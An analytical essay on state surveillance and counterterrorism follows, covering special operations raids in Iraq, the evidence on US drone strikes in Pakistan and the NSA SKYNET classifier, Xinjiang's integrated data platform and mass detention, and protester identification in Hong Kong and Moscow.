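General Stanley McChrystal commanded the special operations task force that hunted al-Qaeda in Iraq. In the task force's early months, troops sent captured phones and papers back in sacks, and days might pass before anyone read them. McChrystal brought analysts and interrogators from several agencies into the same headquarters as the raiding teams, and linked them to thousands of other staff through a daily video conference.

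The aim was to complete the cycle of find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate before the enemy could react. Suppose troops capture a man at midnight, and his contacts hear of it and move within a day. If analysts search his phone in three hours, a drone can be over a contact's house before dawn, but if the search takes three days, the next raid will find the house empty.

McChrystal told Foreign Affairs in 2013 that his task force had carried out 18 raids in Iraq in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006. Extra aircraft and staff accounted for part of the increase. Dana Priest and William Arkin reported in the Washington Post in 2011 that, according to two senior commanders, special operations forces targeted the right homes and people only about half the time.

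The raids did not quickly reduce the violence. Iraq Body Count, which compiles deaths from press and other reports, recorded about 29,000 civilian deaths in 2006, 26,000 in 2007 and 10,000 in 2008. The steep fall came more than a year after the task force had reached 300 raids a month. By then, the United States had sent about 30,000 more troops, and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda. In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro argued that the reinforcements and the tribal revolt each depended on the other to reduce the violence. The revolt probably also made the raids more effective, since men who had lived alongside the insurgents could name them.

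By 2010 al-Qaeda in Iraq was very weak. That June General Ray Odierno, the American commander in Iraq, said his forces had killed or captured 34 of its top 42 leaders in about 90 days. John Brennan later said, as CIA director, that the group had shrunk to perhaps 700 adherents while American forces were in Iraq.

The last American troops left in December 2011. Over the next two years the group attacked prisons to free its members, and in July 2013 it released more than 500 inmates from Abu Ghraib. It captured Mosul in June 2014 and renamed itself the Islamic State. That September the CIA estimated that it had between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters in Iraq and Syria. The civil war in Syria and Sunni anger at the Iraqi government brought in many of these fighters, and surveillance could not have removed either cause. But enough of the organisation had survived the raids to exploit both after the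 Americans left.

### Mir's theory of readable populations

Pakistan's tribal areas, which bordered Afghanistan, had about three million inhabitants. The main targets of US drone strikes there were al-Qaeda, which had a few hundred members in Pakistan; the much larger Pakistani Taliban; and the Haqqani Network, an autonomous ally of the Afghan Taliban. The number of strikes rose from five in 2007 to 122 in 2010.

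In *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018), the political scientist Asfandyar Mir argued that the results of this campaign depended on how "legible" the civilian population was to the state and how fast the state could act on what it learned. To find insurgents hiding among civilians, the state needs to know a great deal about ordinary people. Mir's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* lists three sources of this knowledge: population data from local partners, large-scale interception of communications, and pattern-of-life analysis from drones. Speed depends on how quickly officials can process a lead, who may authorise an attack, and whether an armed drone is close enough.

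Mir found that the United States lacked these capabilities in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007, when al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban recruited freely and expanded their bases. From 2008 it had more drones and extensive covert help from Pakistani intelligence, and both groups lost bases and suffered desertions. In Yemen, American forces did not sustain aerial surveillance of the targeted regions until 2013, the Yemeni government gave poor support, and the rules for strikes were strict. In *Explaining Effectiveness in Modern Counterinsurgency* (2018), Mir extended the argument to six campaigns, including the American one in Iraq from 2007 to 2010. He concluded that a state with enough knowledge and speed could succeed without winning over the population.

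The comparison between the early and late years in Pakistan is persuasive evidence that the campaign as a whole worked, but less persuasive evidence of why. Knowledge, speed and the number of missiles all increased together after 2007, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Did the strikes reduce attacks?

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, estimated the drone programme's effect on insurgent violence. They compared changes over time in parts of the tribal areas where American drones were allowed to fly with changes in parts where they were not, according to Rigterink (2020) in *The Wane of Command*. The comparison matters because violence was changing everywhere. If attacks fell by 6 a month where drones could fly but rose by 5 where they could not, the estimated effect would be 11 fewer attacks a month.

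The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. The affected area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before it began, so the reduction in attacks was 43% to 62% of the earlier level. The damage done by the strikes could not account for the whole reduction in violence. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to insurgents' fear of being targeted, which restricted their movement and communication and made them trust one another less. A weakness of this design is that the effects of anything else that happened only in the areas under the drones could be mistaken for the effects of the drones. The Pakistani army's offensive in South Waziristan in October 2009 is an obvious candidate, though Mir and Moore present further evidence that the drones were responsible.

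Johnston and Sarbahi compared weeks with and without drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas. They reasoned that the week of a strike was partly random because it depended on clouds, the supply of drones and officials' work schedules. Between January 2007 and September 2011, each of the seven tribal districts had an average of 0.88 militant attacks a week overall, but 0.68 in weeks with a strike. They found no basis for concluding that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike.

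If each of the 122 strikes in 2010 prevented 0.2 attacks, together they prevented about 24 that year, or two a month, which is far below Mir and Moore's estimate. Fear may explain the gap. Militants who expect a strike at any time will also be cautious in weeks without one, so comparing weeks with and without strikes doesn't measure the full effect of that caution.

Other researchers found that strikes increased violence. Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, used wind as a natural experiment, since strong wind makes it harder to fly drones but is unlikely to affect terrorism directly. They estimated that strikes between 2006 and 2016 caused up to 19% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced all the results, which confirms the calculations but not the assumption about wind. MHRC's *Killing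 to Multiply?* notes that the wind measurements came from a single town, Miran Shah, while the attacks could occur anywhere in the country. *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, a working paper that used cloud and rain in a similar way, found that strikes increased suicide attacks nationwide in the short run.

Rigterink compared drone strikes that killed a militant leader with strikes that missed. The leader's group carried out more attacks after a killing than after a miss, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the next six months. She thinks this was most likely because new leaders had trouble controlling members who wanted more violence than the leaders did.

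| Study | What it compared | Where it counted attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir and Moore | Areas with and without drones, over time | Tribal areas | 9 to 13 fewer attacks a month |
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Weeks with and without strikes | Tribal areas and their surroundings | About 0.2 fewer attacks per district in a week with a strike |
| Mahmood and Jetter | Strikes as affected by wind | All of Pakistan | Up to 19% of attacks caused by strikes |
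| Rigterink | Leaders hit and leaders missed | Worldwide | 48% to 70% more attacks in three of six months |

Studies found decreases in violence in the areas under the drones and increases in national or worldwide counts. Militants who could not move safely in Waziristan may have had allies in distant cities who could retaliate. Johnston and Sarbahi checked whether violence had shifted to areas up to 150 km away and found that it had decreased slightly there, so any retaliation probably came from farther away. The net effect on violence in Pakistan is still unsettled.

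Attack counts are also a poor guide to whether a network is surviving. If Rigterink is right, a group may attack more often because its leaders are losing control.

### How drones changed al-Qaeda's behaviour

Al-Qaeda's own letters are evidence of how surveillance affected the organisation. Loidolt (2022), in *Were Drone Strikes Effective?*, studied more than 400 Arabic documents that American forces had captured in bin Laden's house. In March 2006 Sheikh Saeed, who managed al-Qaeda's money, told bin Laden that the group worked less efficiently the more strictly it followed security precautions. For the next four years its leaders in Pakistan mostly put efficiency ahead of security. In spring 2008 they received a Taliban delegation and an Al Jazeera journalist, and in 2009 Saeed ran a leadership course.

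In April 2010 Zawahiri ordered a halt to meetings. That summer Attiya Abd al-Rahman, who had taken over al-Qaeda's daily management after a strike killed Saeed, proposed suspending much of the group's activity for two months. Some members were no longer allowed to travel by car. Early in 2011, after narrowly escaping a strike, Attiya warned bin Laden that his next letter might take three months. The delays also affected branches on other continents. In March 2010 al-Qaeda's North African branch asked whether to accept a truce with Mauritania, and by October bin Laden had still not decided.

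The strikes also killed people faster than the group could train replacements. Its head of operations abroad described himself as "not competent", and after he died in December 2009 the leaders struggled to agree on a successor. Three smugglers died one after another while arranging a journey for bin Laden's son.

Loidolt is more cautious about whether the leaders lost control. Subordinates had disobeyed them before the strikes intensified, and by 2010 the group was also short of money. Yet that year it still negotiated a ransom for an Afghan diplomat and sent a team to attack the American base at Bagram. The letters also suggest that the decline began later than Mir describes. He dates the setbacks from 2008, but a senior member wrote in March 2009 that conditions were improving. The two accounts may be compatible, because Mir also studied the Pakistani Taliban, whose internal letters are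 largely missing from the collection.

Fear of informers harmed the groups beyond the direct damage of the strikes. Survivors of a strike seldom knew whether a spy, a phone or a drone had exposed them, so they could suspect anyone. Surviving members told Mir that fighters had deserted and that the groups could not absorb some recruits because they might be spies. In December 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported that death squads in North Waziristan were seizing suspected informers, filming their confessions and killing them.

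It is hard to measure how well such killings deterred informers. *Does Insurgent Selective Punishment Deter Collaboration?* points out that researchers rarely have evidence of why militants chose a particular victim. Johnston and Sarbahi counted attacks on tribal elders, whom militants often accused of helping the enemy, and found slightly fewer in weeks with drone strikes. The result was only weakly significant, and most suspected informers were not elders.

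### Signature strikes and the SKYNET classifier

The CIA sometimes carried out signature strikes, which targeted people whose behaviour matched a suspicious pattern but whose identities it did not know. *The enduring problem of 'grey' drone violence* (Enemark, 2021) lists behaviours that American officials had mentioned, including transporting weapons and "consorting with known militants". Civilians could also match these patterns, because many men in the tribal areas carried guns and militants had contact with relatives and grocers.

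Choosing strike targets by their pattern of behaviour runs into the base-rate problem. Suppose that 300 al-Qaeda members live among Waziristan's 800,000 people, and that a pattern fits 90% of members and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 270 members and about 8,000 others, so only about 3% of those flagged would belong to al-Qaeda. But if the CIA also counted 10,000 similarly behaving fighters from other groups as legitimate targets, just over half of the people flagged would be fighters. A signature can therefore appear far more accurate simply because officials have widened the definition of a target.

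The same problem affected SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. The Intercept published leaked slides about it in May 2015. The software learned from a handful of known couriers, then scored about 55 million phone users on more than 80 features of their calls and travel. Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, received the highest score. He had interviewed bin Laden and other militants, so his movements resembled a courier's.

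According to the slides, the software could find half of the known couriers while wrongly flagging 0.18% of other users, and a refined version wrongly flagged only 0.008%. Among 55 million people, those rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. If there were 1,000 couriers, the refined version would find 500, and about one in ten flagged people would be a courier. If there were only 100 couriers, about one in ninety flagged people would be a courier. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica in 2016 that the NSA had too few known couriers to train or test the software properly.

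The slides do not show that the United States killed anyone because of a score, though the Ars Technica article suggested that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Analysts may have used the scores only to choose whom to investigate, but investigation would not necessarily have cleared Zaidan. A drone crew following him could have seen him meet militants and taken this as confirmation.

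Strikes might also have made phone records harder to interpret. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes how calls surged after strikes, starting with civilians near the explosion and spreading to their contacts' contacts and beyond, until tens of thousands of people were involved. Software looking for unusual calls would have to distinguish militants from all these callers.

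Nobody has a reliable count of the innocent people killed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures below, reported in *Tracking and Targeting* (Suchman, Follis and Weber, 2017), cover several countries, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Count | Coverage | Civilians killed | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Director of National Intelligence | 473 strikes outside war zones, 2009–2015 | 64–116 | 2–5% |
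| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | At least 3,734 strikes, to August 2017 | 753–1,427 | 8–22% |
| Bergen and Tiedemann, cited by Rigterink | Pakistan, 2004–2010 | Not given | 32% |

The definition of a civilian could explain much of the disagreement. Rigterink notes that American officials tended to assume that all men of fighting age were militants. If a strike campaign kills 60 known militants, 30 unidentified men and 10 women and children, the civilian share is 10% under that assumption and 40% if the unidentified men were civilians. Errors in signature strikes would also not show up in the official count, because a man mistaken for a militant would be recorded as one. The unofficial counts have problems too, because militants often sealed off strike sites and Pakistani media published high figures without evidence.

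Long observation did not always prevent mistakes. Drones had circled above a village in North Waziristan for several hours before a strike killed Mamana Bibi, a midwife, on 24 October 2012. She was working in the fields around her home with her grandchildren (Gregory 2016, *Dirty Dancing*).

### Why the groups outlasted the campaign

The number of strikes in Pakistan fell to 48 in 2012, and the campaign had nearly ended by 2018. Much of the campaign's effect had come from fear, and militants had less to fear once the drones left. Mir says the damage to al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban appears to have lasted until 2014, when his study ends.

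By then many militants had moved. In January 2011 bin Laden authorised a complete evacuation of Waziristan, arguing that the Americans could not concentrate their surveillance on men scattered across Pakistan and Afghanistan. Some members refused because they feared arrest in the cities more than drone strikes. The Pakistani army's offensive in North Waziristan in June 2014 pushed many of the Pakistani Taliban into Afghanistan. The United States had spent years studying the population of one small region, and much of what it learned was of little use elsewhere.

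Strikes also could not remove the groups' appeal or govern the territory the groups left. Residents did not necessarily want them back. An article in War on the Rocks, based on interviews across the tribal areas, found widespread hatred of the Pakistani Taliban and some support for the drones. But a group that has lost most of its local support can still recruit a few thousand men. In the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Leadership Targeting and Drones*, Mir suggested that governments should consider managing such enemies, because the conflict is unlikely to end in a clear victory or defeat.

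After the Afghan Taliban took power in 2021, the Pakistani Taliban had a much safer refuge across the border. In 2024 UN monitors estimated that the group had 6,000 to 6,500 fighters in Afghanistan. The Haqqani Network did even better, as its leader, Sirajuddin Haqqani, for whom the United States had offered a reward of up to $10 million, became Afghanistan's interior minister.

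## Xinjiang's integrated data platform and the end of organised Uyghur dissent, from 2014

In Xinjiang, in north-west China, the Chinese government has both surveillance and police, whereas the Americans could watch people in Pakistan's tribal areas but had no police to arrest them. Most of China's roughly 11 million Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, live in Xinjiang. Before 2017 Uyghurs rioted, demonstrated and sometimes carried out deadly attacks. Since then, organised Uyghur opposition inside Xinjiang has almost disappeared from view.

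### Uyghur opposition before the crackdown

Peaceful opposition was already dangerous. In 2014 a court sentenced the economist Ilham Tohti to life in prison. He had run a website about relations between Uyghurs and the Han majority. Violent attacks were scattered, and few attackers had a proven link to the Turkistan Islamic Party, a Uyghur jihadist group based abroad that praised some attacks and claimed others. Most attackers used knives, cars or homemade bombs.

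| Incident | Deaths in official accounts | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Urumqi riots, July 2009 | 197, most of them Han | Exile groups say police killed many Uyghurs |
| Car attack in Beijing, October 2013 | 5, including 3 attackers | |
| Kunming railway station, March 2014 | 35, including 4 attackers | |
| Urumqi market bombing, May 2014 | 43, including 4 attackers | |
| Yarkand, July 2014 | 96, including 59 alleged attackers | An exile leader claimed at least 2,000 |
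| Aksu coal mine, September 2015 | 44, including 28 suspects | Radio Free Asia reported at least 50 |
| Guma, February 2017 | 8, including 3 attackers | |

The government controlled almost all the evidence, and it used the word terrorism very broadly. In December 2013, for example, 16 people died in Konasheher County, near Kashgar. Officials said a gang had attacked the police, while Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that police had raided a house where a family was gathering.

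Official totals are also hard to reconcile. In 2002 the government counted more than 200 terrorist incidents and 162 deaths in Xinjiang between 1990 and 2001. In 2019 China's embassy in London spoke of thousands of incidents and thousands of innocent people killed between the 1990s and 2016. Adding the deaths in the table to the 162 gives about 590, including attackers and people who died outside Xinjiang. Counting smaller incidents would raise the figure, but probably not to several thousand.

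In a March 2019 white paper, the Chinese government said it had destroyed 1,588 violent gangs and arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, or about eight people per gang. Many of those arrested may have done nothing violent. But even by the government's figures, there were many tiny groups and no large organisation.

### How the platform works

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is Xinjiang's main system for combining data from different sources. Police and officials use a phone app to send it information and receive orders. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) draws on the work of a Berlin security company that reverse-engineered a version of the app dated November 2017. The investigators never logged in or connected to the server, so they learned much more about the app than about the central system.

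The platform tracks people's phones, cars and identity cards, and draws on cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel delivery records. It links this data to each person's national identity number. The authorities also took fingerprints, iris scans, blood types and DNA from residents aged 12 to 65, a far more complete register than American forces compiled in Afghanistan.

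Much of the system appears to work by simple rules. At a petrol station, drivers must swipe their identity cards while a camera reads the number plate. If the driver is not the car's registered owner, the platform sends an alert to a nearby official's phone. The official investigates, picks an explanation from a menu, such as that the driver borrowed the car from a relative, and records whether the driver seems suspicious. If so, the police can take over.

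Other alerts concern people who use more electricity than normal, stay abroad too long or leave their registered district without permission. Officials have to ask whether people use any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet traffic. The app also lists 36 types of people for special attention. Human Rights Watch found that they included people who had stopped using smartphones, did not socialise with their neighbours or had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

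Staying offline, as bin Laden had in Pakistan, therefore did not protect people in Xinjiang, where if someone stopped using their phone, that alone could be enough to prompt a visit from an official.

The platform also flags people because of their relationships, and sends officials to question those whose relatives have left the country, bought a new phone number or disappeared from its records. Members of a covert network need to meet, travel and recruit, and each of these activities could now produce an alert about several people at once.

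At checkpoints, the system identifies people by their faces, identity cards or phones. Some have "data doors", which record the identifying numbers of phones without their owners' knowledge. When someone matches a watch list, officers can receive instructions through the app to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved about freely for a week after his release from detention. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to a station. They advised him to avoid public places and told him the list changed every day. After another alarm, on the way home from a water park, he stayed home for weeks.

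Experts disagree about how sophisticated the system is. James Mulvenon, an American intelligence contractor who examined leaked documents for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, called it a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgement. Maya Wang, who led the research for Human Rights Watch's *China's 'Big Brother' App*, says there that it is crude and labour-intensive. The app's code supports Wang's view, at least for 2017. When the platform lost track of someone, officials could choose "has left Xinjiang" from a menu, an option they would not have needed if the platform had been connected to similar systems in the rest of China.

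### What the leaked files show

Several leaks between 2019 and 2022 revealed what happened to people after the platform flagged them.

| Leak | Coverage | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| China Cables | All of Xinjiang, 2017 | A manual for running the camps, and four short bulletins about the platform |
| Karakax List | One county | 311 people interned, with reasons |
| Aksu List | Part of one prefecture, 2016–2018 | Over 2,000 people detained after the platform flagged them |
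| Urumqi police database | Mainly the regional capital | About 250 million police records |
| Xinjiang Police Files | Mainly Konasheher County, to 2018 | Personal data on about 286,000 people, internal speeches, photographs |

A bulletin in the China Cables gives the clearest picture of how flagging led to detention. It covers about a week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, formally detained 706 and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They could not yet deal with another 5,508, in some cases because they could not find them. Of the 18,485 people they dealt with, they sent to camps or formally detained 89%.

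Officials visited the people the platform flagged, a second check that should have removed most of the false alarms. It removed hardly any, because officials had orders to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion. At that week's pace, they would have detained about 850,000 people in a year. One week may not be typical, but the figure makes the common estimate of about a million people interned more plausible.

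The reasons for detention had little to do with violence. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the authorities cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the Aksu List and accused none of them of violence. About four-fifths of that 10% were detained because of something a relative had done. The rest, about 2% of the whole list, were detained for downloading or sharing banned material themselves. One woman, "Ms. T", was detained because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's.

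The Intercept (2021) obtained the Urumqi database, which contained references to people's WeChat messages and bank records. Police had flagged former residents as terrorists for seeking asylum abroad. Human Rights Watch (2023) analysed the same data and found that police had searched about 1.2 million phones in nine months. Just over 1,400 of the phones, roughly one in 850, contained files on the police's banned list. Many of these files were ordinary religious material.

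The Police Files, which a hacker took from police computers, come closest to a full count of detainees. Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, calculated that between 12.3% and 12.7% of non-Han adults in Konasheher county were in camps, detention centres or prisons in 2018. In a recount, the Xinjiang Victims Database's *An estimate on the number of children separated from parents* (2026) identified 21,811 detainees in the county by name, close to Zenz's total of 22,762. Both counts rely largely on the same files, so their agreement is better evidence that the arithmetic is right than that the files are genuine.

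China called the China Cables "pure fabrication". Zenz works for an anti-communist foundation in Washington and has long campaigned on the subject, so the claims need careful checking. But forging the Police Files would have required thousands of fake photographs and consistent family records for a whole county. Reporters from more than a dozen news organisations also checked the material. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 members of their immediate families on the Aksu List.

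### The people behind the system

From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and question families, mostly in villages. They later expanded the visits and, according to Human Rights Watch, sent more than a million officials in all. Some stayed overnight in Uyghur homes and recorded whether the family prayed or used the back door. Informants also reported on their neighbours.

The police also expanded. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found from recruitment notices that Xinjiang advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in the year after Chen Quanguo became its Communist Party secretary in August 2016. Many of the recruits staffed small police stations on street corners. In a speech in May 2017, Chen boasted that 100,000 police and paramilitary officers were hunting suspects. One county assigned 31% of its auxiliary police to guard the camps.

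All this work didn't necessarily make the results accurate. An official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that after local arrest quotas came in, officers began to arrest people at random to fill them, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. Later, tired officials faked their checks. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in his fields and close the case if he said yes. The app rated officials on their performance, which gave them a reason to close cases quickly. A careful plotter might have escaped notice as a result.

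### Why the policy changed in 2017

Preventive repression means acting against people before they organise, based on predicted risk. The political scientists Sheena Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici used the idea in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020) to explain why China moved from arresting suspects to detaining much of a population. They argue that events abroad changed how the leadership saw the threat. Between 2014 and 2016 Uyghurs joined militant groups in Syria and Indonesia, and in August 2016 a suicide bomber attacked the Chinese embassy in Kyrgyzstan. Chinese officials also concluded that they had underestimated how vulnerable the country's Muslims were to jihadist ideas, and set out to immunise the whole population against an "infection".

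This account explains the timing better than domestic violence does, since the worst attacks took place in 2013 and 2014. It also fits the authorities' interest in foreign contacts. *The Karakax List*, Zenz's 2020 study of that leak, shows that all 311 people listed had a relative who had gone abroad and not returned. But the most common reason given for interning them was having too many children, which fits a broader policy of remaking Uyghur society and has no obvious connection to militants in Syria.

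Chen is another possible cause. He had already built a dense police network in Tibet, and the camps expanded rapidly after he arrived in Xinjiang. But China's leader, Xi Jinping, had called for "annihilating blows" against terrorists as early as April 2014. In 2017 Xi ordered more staff, space and money for places of detention, according to a secret speech by the minister of public security, Zhao Kezhi, which Zenz describes in ChinaFile. Chen probably affected the speed and severity of a campaign that the central government wanted.

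Zenz suggests that the leaders had become politically paranoid. In his June 2018 speech, Zhao said that two million people in Xinjiang had been influenced by separatist or pan-Turkic ideas, and more than two million in the south by extremist religion. He did not accuse them of violence. The Police Files also mention a category of "500,000 untrustworthy persons", among them a woman of 32 whose phone was often off. Greitens and her co-authors describe leaders responding to a real but small danger. The two accounts are compatible, because paranoia could explain why the response was so disproportionate.

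China's own explanation also rests on prevention. New Lines Institute's *The Evolution of China’s ‘Preventive Counterterrorism’ in Xinjiang* summarises the official case that the state detects early signs of radicalisation and educates people before they commit attacks. The government calls the camps vocational training centres. In November 2019 its London embassy said there had been no terrorist incident for three years, although officials had reported the knife attack in Guma in February 2017.

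Critics reply that the state punished people for lawful acts, without trials or lawyers. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. The official argument also requires evidence that detaining suspects individually would have failed. The absence of attacks does not show this, and the government has published no such evidence.

### What ended visible dissent

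The dates make it hard to credit the platform with most of the decline in attacks. The developers released the first version of the app in December 2016, and mass detention began in the spring of 2017. The last attack in the table happened between those two dates, but attacks as large as those of 2013 and 2014 had already become rarer by 2016. Ordinary policing probably explains part of that earlier decline, since Xinjiang's prosecutors approved about 27,000 arrests in 2014, nearly double the number in 2013.

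The groups were also small, and a group of eight people with knives may not outlast its first attack. But new groups had kept appearing for years despite arrests, and their small size can't explain why that stopped.

Mass detention could explain the end of organised dissent even if the platform had been useless at finding opponents. If Konasheher's police had detained 12.5% of adults by lottery, a ten-person cell would have had a 74% chance of losing at least one member (1 − 0.875^10). Interrogators could then have questioned the captured members about the rest. The authorities also held many of the young and middle-aged men from whom an armed group would recruit.

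Detention also put pressure on families. The Xinjiang Victims Database found 3,772 children in Konasheher who had lost both parents, or their only parent, almost always to detention. Most commonly, the father received a long prison term in 2017 and the mother went to a camp the next year. A person willing to risk prison might still hesitate if the police could also detain a spouse or brother. Uyghurs abroad faced the same threat, because phoning home could get a relative interned.

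Closed borders cut militants off from training, money and escape. The authorities recalled passports across Xinjiang in late 2016 and watched closely for people returning from abroad. Earlier militants had relied on camps in Afghanistan or Syria, but a group that could not leave Xinjiang had no such refuge.

Data fusion probably strengthened all these measures. It helped officials pick people to detain, stopped suspects from travelling and made it hard for people to know what was safe. But the police locked up so many people for such weak reasons that accurate detection can't have been essential. A fairer test of the platform would compare similar counties that received it at different times before mass detention began, but the two arrived almost together everywhere. Mass detention, backed by closed borders and threats to families, seems the more likely main cause of the end of organised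 dissent.

### Private opposition and the protests of 2022

The decline in large attacks is probably real. Five occurred in the two years from October 2013. If they had continued at two a year, there would have been ten in the five years after February 2017. Even if censors had an 80% chance of hiding each attack, they would have had only about an 11% chance of hiding all ten. A stabbing in a village, or leaflets that police quickly collected, would be much easier to conceal.

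Silence is much weaker evidence of what people think, because when a phone call can lead to a camp, both opponents and supporters of the government have reason to say nothing. Chen didn't assume that silence meant loyalty. He said in his May 2017 speech that some detainees might not be properly "transformed" even after three or five years, and that releasing them would cause trouble.

Some opposition continued in secret even at the height of the campaign. In 2018 an anonymous source in Xinjiang sent Radio Free Asia the Aksu List and recordings from inside a detention building. Other insiders leaked the China Cables and the Karakax List through Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur exile. These sources took great risks, but a lasting organisation needs many more people than the one or two it takes to leak a file.

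Public protest returned in 2022, during China's Covid lockdowns. In September Radio Free Asia reported, citing a local police officer, that police had detained more than 600 people in Ghulja after residents protested against a lockdown that had left many short of food. On 24 November a fire in a locked-down district of Urumqi killed ten people, all Uyghurs by most accounts. The next night crowds marched to government buildings, and the city soon promised to ease the restrictions.

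Most of the people in the videos from Urumqi appeared to be Han. They lived among the same cameras and checkpoints as Uyghurs but had much less reason to fear being sent to a camp. This suggests that surveillance alone did not keep people off the streets, and that the expected punishment mattered more. The evidence is imperfect because an angry crowd can form in an evening without a covert network, and demanding an end to a lockdown was less dangerous than demanding Uyghur rights. A Uyghur student, Kamile Wayit, received a three-year sentence after reportedly sharing a video of the protests.

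Uyghur opposition also remained active beyond the reach of the Chinese police. Exiles demonstrated in Istanbul, Munich and Washington, and in 2021 many testified before an unofficial tribunal in London. The Turkistan Islamic Party kept fighting in Syria and helped overthrow Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Reuters reported in June 2025 that about 3,500 foreign fighters, most of them Uyghurs, would join a new division of the Syrian army. People who leave may be more committed than those who stay, so their activity can't show how many people in Xinjiang share their views. But it makes it unlikely that the movement in Xinjiang collapsed simply because Uyghurs lost interest.

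### Xinjiang since 2022

By 2022 the street checks had become much less visible. Chen had planned for this in 2018, when he told officials there would be just as many police but they would be harder to see. Xinjiang got new party secretaries in December 2021 and July 2025, but neither change brought a general release of prisoners. The authorities had moved many detainees from the camps to prisons to serve long sentences.

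Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that officials also used the platform to vet applicants for police jobs and to choose workers for factories elsewhere in China. In January 2020, the company that built the platform won a contract worth nearly $43 million for a similar system in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has a large Hui Muslim population.

Uyghurs who escaped earlier are still at risk. In February 2025, Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than a decade.

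In July 2026 the Xinjiang Victims Database estimated that by 2018 detention had separated at least 143,228 children in southern Xinjiang from both parents or their only parent. It applied Konasheher county's rate of 4.22% to the whole south, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how typical that county was. The leaked police files end in 2018, and much less is known about whom the platform flags now.

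## Protesters identified by face and phone in Hong Kong, Russia and Iran, 2019 to 2026

Street protesters, unlike members of a covert network, gather in view of cameras. Their numbers protect them, because police can arrest only a small part of a large crowd. Face recognition and phone records weaken this protection by letting police identify protesters and arrest them one at a time after the crowd has gone home. Police in Hong Kong, Russia and Iran all did this to some extent, though the tools and punishments differed greatly.

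### Masks and seized phones in Hong Kong

In June 2019 crowds marched in Hong Kong against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Organisers claimed nearly two million people for the march on 16 June, while police counted 338,000 at its peak. The movement had no central leadership that police could arrest. Protesters debated tactics on an internet forum and in Telegram groups, mostly under false names, and many wore masks in the street.

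Protesters in Hong Kong feared face recognition, though it is unclear whether police used it on them. In August 2019 a crowd sawed down a "smart" lamp post that the government said could not recognise faces. Bloomberg reported in October that police had had access to face-matching software for at least three years, but could not establish whether they had used it at the protests. That month the government banned masks at demonstrations. Crowds defied the ban immediately, and protests continued into 2020.

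Phone forensics, the extraction of messages, contacts and location history from seized phones, gave the police more solid evidence. In January 2020 John Lee, then Hong Kong's security secretary, told legislators that phones had formed part of the evidence in 1,429 cases between June and November 2019, involving 3,721 devices. Police made roughly 6,000 protest arrests in about the same period, so they examined around six phones for every ten arrests. These figures do not show how many of the phones led police to other people. Joshua Wong, one of the city's best-known activists, said that prosecutors had used messages from his phone although he never gave police the password.

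Hong Kong's 2019 protest movement was leaderless, but some participants knew more than others about who was involved. Ivan Ip, who ran a Telegram group with more than 20,000 members, said that the police who arrested him in June 2019 made him unlock his phone and copied the membership list. But most members had never met him, and many of the names on the list were false.

Hong Kong's large protests ended in 2020. In late March the government responded to the pandemic by banning public gatherings of more than four people. On 30 June Beijing imposed a national security law with a maximum sentence of life in prison, and police arrested about 370 people at protests the next day. Prosecutors later charged 47 opposition figures over an unofficial primary election, and 45 received sentences of four to ten years. More than 150,000 people have left for Britain.

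Hong Kong police arrested 10,279 people over the 2019 protests and prosecuted fewer than 3,000. The arrests amount to about 3% of participants if only 338,000 people took part, or about 0.5% if two million did. The national security law made the possible punishment much worse but did not make arrest more likely.

As of November 2026, the Hong Kong police planned to add facial recognition to their camera network, which officials expect to reach 60,000 cameras by 2028. This might make a new movement harder to start, but the 2019 movement had stopped more than six years earlier.

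### Arrests before and after protests in Moscow

Moscow connected its cameras to face recognition much earlier, in January 2020. The city extended the system to the metro that year and now has more than 200,000 cameras. Part of the software is FindFace, made by the Russian company NtechLab.

On 21 April 2021 supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny demonstrated across Russia. OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political arrests, counted more than 800 detentions in Saint Petersburg that day but only about 30 in Moscow. Over the following days Moscow police went to people's homes and workplaces with pictures of them at the protest. Some of those visited were journalists who had been covering it.

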